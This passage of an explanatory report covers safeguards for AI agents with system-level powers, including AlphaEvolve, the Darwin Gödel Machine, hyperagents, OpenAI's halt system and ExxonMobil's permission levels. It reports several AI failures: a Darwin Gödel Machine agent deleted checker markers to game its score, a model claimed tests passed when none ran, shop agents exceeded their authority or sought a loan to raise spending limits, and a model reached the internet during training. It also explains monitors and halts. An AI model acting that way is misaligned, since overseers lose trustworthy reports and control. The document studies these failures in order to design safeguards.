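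Luna could choose its staff but needed people to dismiss anyone. This makes sense because a shop worker who loses a job may be unable to pay rent, and Andon Labs guarantees its workers' pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. OneManCompany's agents could dismiss each other but needed a person to approve new ones. This also makes sense, because a company can reinstall a software agent it removed by mistake, while taking on an agent that a stranger wrote is riskier because it comes with its own instructions and tools.

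These limits held only because people were watching. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an Anthropic employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire. At Andon Market, software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab to violations. Even so, etailment reports that the lab has had to step in several times because Luna overlooked labour law.

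According to bzh.life, Luna also applied for a loan. If a lender had agreed, Luna would have raised its own spending limit above what Andon Labs had given it.

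## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: AI that rewrites schedulers and agent code

Luna ran its shop from hour to hour, ordering stock and changing shifts as problems came up. An AI can also change a system by redesigning part of it, testing the new design and then leaving it to run. Researchers announced two systems of this kind in May 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had written a rule that helps place jobs on the machines in Google's data centres. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

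### Proposing, scoring and keeping

AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can grade the answer. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and gives it one or more scores. The system then repeats the same steps:

1. It takes a program from its database, plus a few earlier ones as inspiration.
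2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. If the result is promising, the new program joins the database.

The database holds a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later one can use. To save computation, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop any program that fails them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. When Novikov's team gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier programs, it did worse on both mathematical problems they used for the comparison.

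### Which machine gets the job

Google's data centres use software called Borg to assign each job to a machine with enough free processors and memory. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call that idle capacity stranded.

AlphaEvolve's rule gives each available machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so a machine scores badly if the job would use up one resource much faster than the other.

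Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it.

| | Machine X | Machine Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free before the job | 10 processors, 40 GB | 20 processors, 20 GB |
| c | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| m | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score | −2.8 | −5.25 |
| Free after the job | 6 processors, 24 GB | 16 processors, 4 GB |

The job goes to X. If the next job needs 16 processors and 16 GB of memory, Y can take it. But if the first job had gone to Y, the second would have to wait, because Y would be short of memory and X has only 10 free processors. It would have to wait even though the two machines together would have 26 processors and 44 GB free.

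The formula's first two terms give emptier machines higher scores, so a machine with exactly 4 processors and 16 GB free, which the job would fill perfectly, scores −4 and ranks below X. Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as tailored to Google's own jobs and machines. It isn't a general packing rule and might do badly elsewhere.

Google's staff did much of the work surrounding AlphaEvolve's search. They chose the problem and built a simulator that replays past workloads, which served as the evaluator. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using. Staff then tested the new rule on recent workloads not used in the search, found that it beat the old one, and rolled it out to the whole fleet of machines. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it had by then been in production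 for over a year.

The design also limited the harm a bad rule could do. Borg decides which machines are able to run a job, and AlphaEvolve's rule only ranks them, so a mistake could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it. Engineers can read the whole rule in a minute. Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network to rank the machines, but AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand and debug.

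Borg manages computing jobs rather than agents, so this is a related case of system-level change. It involves the same power over resources that the support desk's manager used when it moved tokens between queues. However, AlphaEvolve only proposed the change to how Google divides its resources, and people implemented it. Once in place, the rule ran without a language model, as IBM's old policy for processor time did.

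### What else AlphaEvolve has rewritten

AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine for multiplying matrices by 23 percent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this slightly sped up the development of its own successor. Halving the training time would take 69 improvements of 1 percent each, and Novikov and colleagues say each round of feedback takes months.

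The later results are broader. In 2025 AlphaEvolve's contribution to Google's AI chips was to remove unnecessary bits from one circuit, which other design tools also caught. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design the next generation of those chips. In two days the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast temporary memory, which had previously taken people months. It also changed how the database Spanner reorganises stored data, which cut the extra writing by 20 percent. Outside Google, the logistics company FM Logistic used it to plan routes that were 10.4 percent more efficient. An update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025) notes that Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026.

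### An agent that rewrites its own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for nearly all real software, so the DGM tests each change instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) also builds on Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a method that Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in 2024. In ADAS, a meta-agent writes new agents as code, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones, but the meta-agent itself never changes. In the DGM, the agent that solves the test problems also writes its own successors.

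The language model stays the same throughout, and what changes is the harness, including the tools, the prompts and the order of work. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them. Each of the 80 rounds produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
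2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if the child can still edit code. The most promising agents get 200 tasks.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

One successful change was a tool that replaces a single passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and returns an error if the passage occurs more than once. Many later improvements built on the agent that introduced this tool. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, so some of their gain may come from using more compute on each task.

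The best agent raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The team also tested versions with parts of the method removed to find out which parts mattered. The table gives scores on the smaller task sets used during the search, so the Polyglot figures differ from those for the full benchmark.

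| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench. It could gain 19 of them with a meta-agent that never improved, and self-improvement added the other 11. Removing the archive lowered the score far more than removing self-improvement did, because one bad change then held back every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a version that kept only improvements would have discarded them. A successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, chooses parents by how well their descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*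 (2026).

The Polyglot results also show that scores on the tasks used to select an agent can overstate its improvement. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on those tasks and 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 percent on both. Some of the apparent gain came from luck or from features that suited the selection tasks.

The new harnesses vary in how well they work with other models. The one developed on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0 to 59.5 percent on that benchmark. But the one developed on Polyglot, where the search had used OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second is weak evidence. They also note that stronger models need less elaborate harnesses on current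 coding benchmarks, so some of what the DGM discovered in 2025 may no longer be useful.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, the same team used the DGM to fix a fault in the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

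To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2, with half for avoiding such imitations and half for using tools in every call to the model.

After 150 rounds, the top two agents scored well in very different ways. Agent 96 reached 1.67 by dealing with part of the problem, and its ancestors had tried approaches such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the checker found nothing even though the model could still invent results.

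The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. But the check relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit, so they could still alter the evidence. An automatic search would have ranked agent 114 first, but people found the problem by looking at what it had changed.

### Hyperagents

The DGM gets better at improving itself only because its test and its self-improvement both involve writing code. An agent that got better at writing poems would not get better at editing its own software. The DGM's designers also wrote a fixed step, specific to coding tasks, that turns test results into instructions for the next change.

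*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step under the agent's control. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta-agent that can rewrite the whole program, including itself. AlphaEvolve had a limited version of this, since its model could suggest instructions for its own prompts, but hyperagents can change any of their code.

The new system did about as well as the DGM on coding and much better than the original DGM at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, where it got 71 percent right. The starting agent scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format. A coin toss would get half of a balanced set right, so the real improvement in judgement is much smaller than 71 points. When the researchers rewrote the DGM's fixed step by hand for this task, it scored 59 percent. The new system's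 lead over that version was not statistically significant, but hyperagents have the advantage here of not needing the manual rewrite.

One experiment tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new subject. The team took hyperagents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The team froze the meta-agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

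| What the new run started with | Gain in grading accuracy (median, 0 to 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing from the earlier runs | 0.0 |
| The old task agent | 0.100 |
| The old meta-agent | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta-agent. In the earlier runs, hyperagents had added code to track scores across generations and a memory to store their conclusions. One note recorded that a change had made the reviewer accept 94 percent of papers, and the next version corrected the problem.

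Other results make the gain look less dramatic. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so part of what the meta-agent carried over may have been the ability to fix that. When a hyperagent started from a human-designed grader that already worked, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. With 200 rounds and a meta-agent that could change, a run that inherited nothing reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 for one that inherited both parts, so the inherited experience mostly saved time.

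So the procedure that writes improvements can now change itself, but in the main experiments it cannot change the procedure that judges them. The researchers fixed the tests and the method of picking parents, partly for safety, though they also report early trials in which the system could revise how it picks parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe the fixed parts as a limit that future systems could remove. Agent 114 is a good reason to be careful about letting a system edit its own tests, because that is an easier way to raise its score than getting better. In the support desk example, the test is one of the outer limits.

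### Design time and run time

Kimi K2.5 creates subagents while it works on a job, so its changes take effect immediately. AlphaEvolve and the DGM make their changes at design time, before the new version does any real work, which leaves time to test it and for a person to read the code. But a design-time change can last for years and affect every job, as Borg's rule does, whereas a Kimi subagent normally affects only the job it was created for.

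| | What the AI can rewrite | What it cannot change | Who puts the result to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program | The evaluator and the rest of the program | The people who set the problem |
| DGM | Its own harness | The model, the tests and how the system picks parents | Nobody outside the experiment |
| Hyperagents | Its own harness, including the meta-agent | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, how the system picks parents | Nobody outside the experiment |

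The distinction is less clear for some agents. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes, rewrites its own tools while fixing a software fault. This lets it adapt to that fault, but it has no separate stage for testing a new tool before relying on it.

Design-time search runs thousands of untested programs, so it needs a place where they can fail safely. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes a version that runs each candidate as an isolated job and then discards the job. The DGM and hyperagents ran in sandboxes, closed-off environments with limits on time and network access. Their logs and archives also let people trace each change and return to an earlier version. Sandboxes need testing as much as the programs inside them, because the Hugging Face break-in began with agents in a supposedly closed test.

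### How much of its own research Claude leads

Designing harnesses and speeding up training are part of building AI, and AI companies now give much of that work to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

"Led" here means AL4 on the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

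To reach AL5, an AI would have to identify a problem, decide what work the problem required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human help. For Borg, AlphaEvolve only developed and tested the solution. Google's staff identified the stranded capacity, turned it into a problem with a score, and deployed the solution.

The 26 percent also measures a share of work rather than system-level autonomy. Claude could lead the writing of a training program without having any say over which projects get computing power. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. These are good evidence of who did what, but they leave room for judgement about whether an AI led a task or only collaborated on it.

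Supervision at this scale is largely automatic. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an online monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

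### When there is no cheap score

The head of support might use AlphaEvolve to find the best escalation time for unsolved tickets. A simulator that replays last year's tickets under each proposed rule would be a less reliable evaluator than Google's replay of its old workloads. A computing job needs roughly the same processors and memory whichever machine it runs on, so Google's records are a good guide to what would have happened under another rule. Customers who wait 48 hours behave differently from customers who wait 24, and if the desk has always used 24, its records don't show how many would have left during a longer wait.

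The desk could try each rule on real customers, but this is slow and expensive. Suppose 2 percent of customers leave under the present rule and 2.5 percent would leave under a worse one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, the desk would need about 14,000 customers under each rule. Testing 80 rules, one for each round of the DGM's search, would take more than a million customers. Even at two weeks per trial, running them one after another would take three years.

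A score that is easier to measure, such as the number of tickets closed each day, would make the search possible, but an agent can close tickets without helping anyone. A rough measure like that may be good enough for a person choosing between two or three rules. A search through thousands of rules is much more likely to find one that exploits the measure's flaws, as the DGM did after two changes.

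Judgements can replace measurements, but they have their own problems. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues did not optimise it for problems that depend on such grades. Dochkina's experiments on team structure also had the weakness of relying on judgements. The hyperagents that reviewed papers learned from human reviewers' real decisions, so they learned to agree with reviewers, who may be wrong about which papers are good.

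The desk could still hand part of the problem to an AI. The desk can test overnight, on old tickets for which a person has already recorded the right answers, whether a technical agent can solve a known fault with 1.2 million tokens a day instead of 2 million. An AI could use that test to search through thousands of ways to divide the tokens. The head of support would keep control of the escalation time, and could change it once or twice a year and wait to see which customers renewed.

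## What must be in place before agents are given these powers

The head of support could let an agent divide the tokens because the desk could test it on old tickets with known answers. The desk has no such test for a manager agent that adds ten agents on a Sunday night, so it would need other safeguards before allowing that. Companies already apply most of these to employees, who have limited logins, spending caps and a boss who answers for them. But agents can create other agents, so each safeguard also has to work for agents created after it was set up.

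In the table, "in use" means that an organisation has reported running the safeguard, and "proposed" means that it exists mainly as a design.

| Power | What has to exist first | How its absence shows | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | An identity for every agent, with no more permissions than its creator could give | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or one agent gets another to do what it may not do itself | Identities in use; shrinking permissions proposed |
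| Communication | Set links, and a record of where shared information came from | One agent's invention becomes fact for the others | Tests of isolation in use; source labels proposed |
| Rules | A trial before each change, and a way to undo it | A bad rule stays because nobody connects it to the harm | Tested for software such as Borg; proposed for live fleets |
| Resources | Budgets that the harness enforces | Spending grows with every new agent | In use |
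| All four | Records that link each action to the delegation behind it | Investigators blame the last agent in the chain | In use inside single companies; proposed between them |
| All four | Tests of the whole fleet | Every agent passes and the fleet fails | Early methods only |
| All four | A halt that reaches every descendant | Subagents outlive the agent that created them | In use at OpenAI, without published independent tests |
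| All four | A named owner with written limits and time to review | People approve without reading | Written limits in use; caps on review load proposed |

### Staffing: identities and shrinking permissions

An agent without its own identity has to use a shared one, such as the support desk's login. The log then shows only that "support" refunded $100 at 2 a.m., and nobody can tell which agent issued the refund. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a separate identity, because the nine technical agents made from one specification would otherwise look the same. They also recommend tying each identity to a named person. Mature standards for this already exist.

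Permissions are less settled. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that a human owner issues to one agent, listing what the agent may do and for how long. The owner can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. Under *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, an agent that delegates to another should pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs, and it can't pass on any that it lacks.

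On the support desk, the manager agent might be allowed to approve refunds up to $500 and read every customer's history. It creates a refund agent with a $100 limit and access to one customer's history at a time. If the refund agent creates a helper, the helper's limit can't exceed $100, even if its instructions set a higher one. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest rules about which permissions an agent may pass on at all, because an agent that judges refunds well may still trust the wrong agents with them.

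These limits fail if an agent can get another agent with more permissions to act for it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a technical agent that can't pay refunds writes "Approved, please pay $100" to a refund agent, which pays because language models tend to treat such a message as a legitimate instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking each sensitive action against the original authority when it happens, not only at the start of a job. Giving agents fewer permissions to begin with also helps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reduced the standing privileges in its research systems since the Hugging Face incident.

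### Communication: knowing where information came from

Reid and colleagues describe a failure in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Over four days, they each spent more than eight hours looking for it, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

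A label showing who created the file and from what source would have made the mistake easier to spot. Messages with fixed fields would also have helped. An agent that receives "two nights in Sydney" as free text may guess where the traveller is leaving from, whereas an empty field marked "departure airport" gives it a reason to stop and ask. Reid and colleagues rate fixed fields among the most effective technical safeguards. They also recommend mixing models from different companies, but the Village already did that and the error still spread.

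New links between agents can also expose private information. In one study, models that summarised meetings leaked private details about 40 percent of the time, even when explicitly told not to. A manager agent that opens a link should therefore restrict what data can cross it rather than rely on instructions. The restriction needs testing too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models continually trying to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

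### Resources: limits outside the agent

The harness should enforce a manager agent's token limit, because the agent can exceed a limit that is only written in its prompt. For example, the harness can refuse every call after the agent has used 40 million tokens in a day. Reid and colleagues suggest similar limits on how many subagents can run at once and how often they can call other software.

Budgets need a different inheritance rule from permissions. An agent can copy a permission to many subagents, but it has to divide a budget among them:

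permissions of each subagent ⊆ permissions of its creator

budget the creator keeps + budgets of all its subagents ≤ creator's original budget

Kimi's orchestrator was not bound by the second rule, because each new subagent had its own step allowance. This matters for money too. If the manager agent copies a $100 refund limit to 50 agents, each can stay within its limit while the group pays out $5,000 at once, so the desk also needs a cap on total refunds.

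Without a cap, one difficult job can use up the budget for everything else. Bhati's review of research on coding agents, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), cites a benchmark of very long tasks on which attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens. No configuration in the initial study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. A single attempt of that size would use two-thirds of the support desk's daily tokens. Bhati recommends checkpoints at which the system stops a job, or passes it to a person, if further attempts aren't making progress.

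### Rules: a trial, a way back and a test of the whole fleet

Tomašev and colleagues propose writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can keep every version and check a new one before using it. The support desk could do the same with its escalation and refund rules. The manager agent would submit a new version, the harness would test it on old tickets or a small share of new ones, and the head of support could restore the previous version with one command. Google tested Borg's new rule on recent workloads before using it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its old agents in an archive, but neither had to undo a change in a fleet while it was serving customers.

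Agents need to be tested together as well as separately, because good agents can work badly together. Bhati cites CooperBench, a set of more than 600 collaborative coding tasks, on which agents were about 30 percent less successful when they cooperated than when one agent did both halves of the work. Reid and colleagues advise starting with a few agents and a short list of permitted actions in a closed environment, then adding more. They also recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as removing a subagent, delaying a reply or returning two contradictory results, to see whether the fault spreads through the fleet.

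These tests are expensive because the same fleet can behave differently each time. If a fleet has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure on any given day, the number of simulated days n needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

At 40 million tokens a day, that comes to about 12 billion tokens. The manager agent might then add a checker, which would make the result out of date. A cap of 40 agents helps because the desk can test the largest and busiest fleet its limits allow, as well as its current one. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between what current methods evaluate and what happens in deployment, and call for new standards.

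### Stopping a fleet in 35 seconds

One way to stop a fleet is to have the orchestrator tell its subagents to stop, and have them tell theirs, which Reid and colleagues call recursive shutdown. It depends on every agent passing the order on. If an orchestrator has 10 subagents, each of those has 10, and each of those has 10 more, there are 1,000 agents at the bottom. When each step works 99 percent of the time, the chance that the order reaches a particular one of them is

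0.99³ ≈ 0.97

and about 30 keep running. Giving every agent a limited lifespan ensures that the stragglers eventually stop too.

OpenAI instead cuts off the job's access to the model. On 9 November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central system for its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job gets an ID when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that ID is still authorised. After a halt order, the check fails. The delay comes from a cache that handles the huge number of checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, all requests are refused.

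An agent can't choose its next action without the model, so this halt reaches every descendant running under the same job ID, whether or not it cooperates. The halt does not undo what the agents have already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying program may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a script an agent has already started could continue. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

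The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and if they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. In the slowest case these rules allow, an hour passes before the 35-second halt begins. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a faster response in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI estimated in August that such monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers.

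A company that rents its models could build a simpler shutdown mechanism by sending every agent's model calls through one program and switching that program off in an emergency.

### ExxonMobil's five levels of permission

Written limits on what an AI may change are the organisational counterpart to these controls. *Separating Capability from Permission*, which engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil published in July 2026, rates an application on two scales. The first, C1 to C5, covers what the application can do, from a model that gives results when called to a system that could run an entire operation. The second, A1 to A5, covers what the company allows it to do. The support-desk examples in the table are invented.

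| Permission | What people do | Scope | On the support desk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, "hands on" | Call the agent for each task | One task | An employee asks for a summary of a ticket |
| A2, "instructions on" | Decide, and carry out the decision | Decision support | The manager agent recommends ten new agents, and the head of support creates them |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise, approve or reverse actions | Workflow | The manager agent moves tokens while a person watches and can move them back |
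| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and constraints in advance | System | The manager agent runs the desk all weekend to meet a target |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Organisation | Agents run customer support in every country under company policy |

An application's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C4 application can have A4 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, they lower the permission level by one and ask again. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a new design. ExxonMobil expects most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

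One of its fleets finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervisor agent passes requests to four specialised subagents. Each subagent rates only C3, but together they can turn "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out, so the fleet rates C4. The company still runs it at A3, with a person monitoring the results and approving consequential steps, because an unchecked repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The tools receive the identity of the user behind each request, a counter stops endless loops, and the agents can't alter the log.

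The engineers justify A3 partly by saying that repairs are reversible, but they also warn that a bad repair can lower data quality without anyone noticing. The error can't be reversed until someone finds it, and restoring a table doesn't undo decisions already made from it. ExxonMobil keeps a second fleet, which advises oil-field engineers, at A2 because equipment of the wrong size is hard to replace once it is down a well. The two cases show how the company assigns ratings, but they come with no figures on errors prevented or work delayed.

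A4 does not imply system-level autonomy, despite its "system" scope. The data fleet has a fixed set of subagents, and moving it to A4 would not let it create new ones. A company using these levels for a fleet would do better to assign a separate level to each power, such as A4 for tokens and A2 for escalation rules.

### Money, risk and human attention

Bhati, writing in September 2026, treats autonomy as something that an organisation pays for out of three budgets. Money covers tokens, tools and testing. The risk budget is the amount of harm from failures that the organisation will accept, and the attention budget is the time people have for reviewing, answering questions and cleaning up. The best plan is the one with the highest value of

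E(V) − λC − μE(L) − νH

where E(V) is the expected value of the work that passes every check, C is the cost, E(L) is the expected loss from failures and H is the human attention needed. The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν. Security requirements are not part of this trade-off, because every plan has to meet them. The formula is a proposal, and Bhati reports no new experiments.

A company can run out of time to review its agents' work long before it runs out of money to run them. Bhati cites research which found that the author of an average code change at Google spends about 60 minutes guiding it through review. Suppose a company's agents each cost $40 a day and produce four changes a day. The company can spend $4,000 a day on agents, and its eight engineers each have five hours a day for review, or 40 hours in total. It will accept one serious fault every two days. All these figures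 are invented except the 60 minutes.

If a person spends an hour on every change, the engineers can handle 40 changes a day, which is the output of ten agents. The company has enough money for 100. It could let automatic checks cover most of the routine changes, which make up 80 percent of the total, so that each takes a person only three minutes. The average review then falls to

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 60 = 14.4 minutes

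and the engineers can keep up with 41 agents. But the automatic checks are less reliable. Suppose that they miss a serious fault in one routine change out of 200, while a full review misses one in 1,000.

| Budget | Agents it allows with full review | Agents it allows with lighter review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 100 | 100 |
| Human attention | 10 | 41 |
| Risk | 125 | 29 |
| Largest fleet within all three | 10 | 29 |

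Lighter review nearly triples the fleet, and then risk becomes the limit. Buying more computing would make no difference in either case.

A study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, cited by Bhati, offers some evidence of such a bottleneck in real software work. In the study, the move to autonomous agents raised commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, so each release involved about 2.2 times as many commits as before. Review is a likely reason, though agents may also split the same work into smaller commits.

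### The case against heavy approval

If reviewers can handle only ten agents, the company gains little from having more. Waiting for approval also slows agents down to human speed, and when requests come too often, people start to approve them by reflex, so the delay no longer provides protection. Reid and colleagues add that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that nobody can list in advance. The usual solution is to restrict the system until they can list its behaviour, which makes it much less useful.

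It is best for people to focus on reviewing changes to the system and let agents handle individual tasks within tested limits. Reviewing 5,000 tickets a week for five minutes each would take 417 hours. If the manager agent makes four structural changes a week, reviewing each for two hours would take eight hours, and each review would cover every ticket the change affects. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want routine work to run freely, with the system requiring a justification or human intervention when it encounters high uncertainty or something unexpected.

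Before agents are given these powers, a company needs reviewers who read what they approve, and it can test whether they do. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known mistakes to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the fleet of agents down or adding reviewers when that load is reached. It makes sense to write this rule in advance, because few companies would want to slow down a fleet they are paying for.

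Having another AI give the approvals would save more time, but it is a weaker check than it seems. An evaluation of more than 350 language models, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. An AI manager can also be too lenient, as Seymour Cash was with Claudius.

### Following an action back to a person

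Suppose the head of support authorises the manager agent, which authorises a refund agent, which authorises a helper, and the helper pays $100 to the wrong customer. A log of the payment identifies the helper. To find out why it paid, an investigator needs the instruction, permissions and context that each agent passed to the next. Even a complete record may not reveal a decisive step because, as Reid and colleagues point out, several reasonable actions can combine to cause harm.

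Tomašev and colleagues propose signed reports for delegation chains that run through several companies. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement about it along with B's own work. A can't watch C, so it checks whether B is a competent supervisor. A holds B responsible for the whole job, and B can seek compensation from C. A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true, so the arrangement depends on someone having certified B's way of checking.

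In a long chain of delegation, the person at the top can't realistically audit the agent at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent can accept liability only if a company, an insurer or a deposit covers the damages, so a fleet of agents without such backing would have to stop and ask at every firebreak.

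Inside one company, it is simpler to name an owner. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to a role in advance, which also covers failures that no single agent caused. But the owner needs real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", where a person has little influence over a system but is there to take the blame. A head of support who answers for the fleet must be able to read its records and halt it, and must have those eight hours a week.

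### Widening and withdrawing authority

A fleet of agents that performs well should presumably get more freedom. ExxonMobil can move an application up or down between levels A2 and A3 without rating its capability again. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Tomašev and colleagues propose making changes to an agent's freedom partly automatic. New agents would have strict caps and reliable ones would have few, while a sudden drop in an agent's reputation would cancel its permissions all the way down the chain of delegation. They recognise that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy jobs.

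Some powers provide evidence of good performance much more slowly than others. After n changes without a harmful one, the highest rate of harm that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 500 harmless token transfers, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of harmful transfers is 0.6 percent. After 20 harmless rule changes, the equivalent limit is 14 percent, and at two changes a month, reaching 20 takes ten months. Both figures assume that someone would have noticed any harm. So the head of support could reasonably stop reviewing token transfers within weeks and still be reading every new rule a year later.

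Feng and colleagues have proposed autonomy certificates, not yet adopted, which would use their five levels of user involvement to govern agents working alone or together. Before connecting to an agent, a customer's company could then check how much supervision it needs. But the levels don't cover the four powers, and a fleet that reorganises itself could make its certificate out of date within hours. For fleets, a certificate would be more useful if it listed the powers and their outer limits, and lapsed when either changed.

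### Agents that belong to someone else

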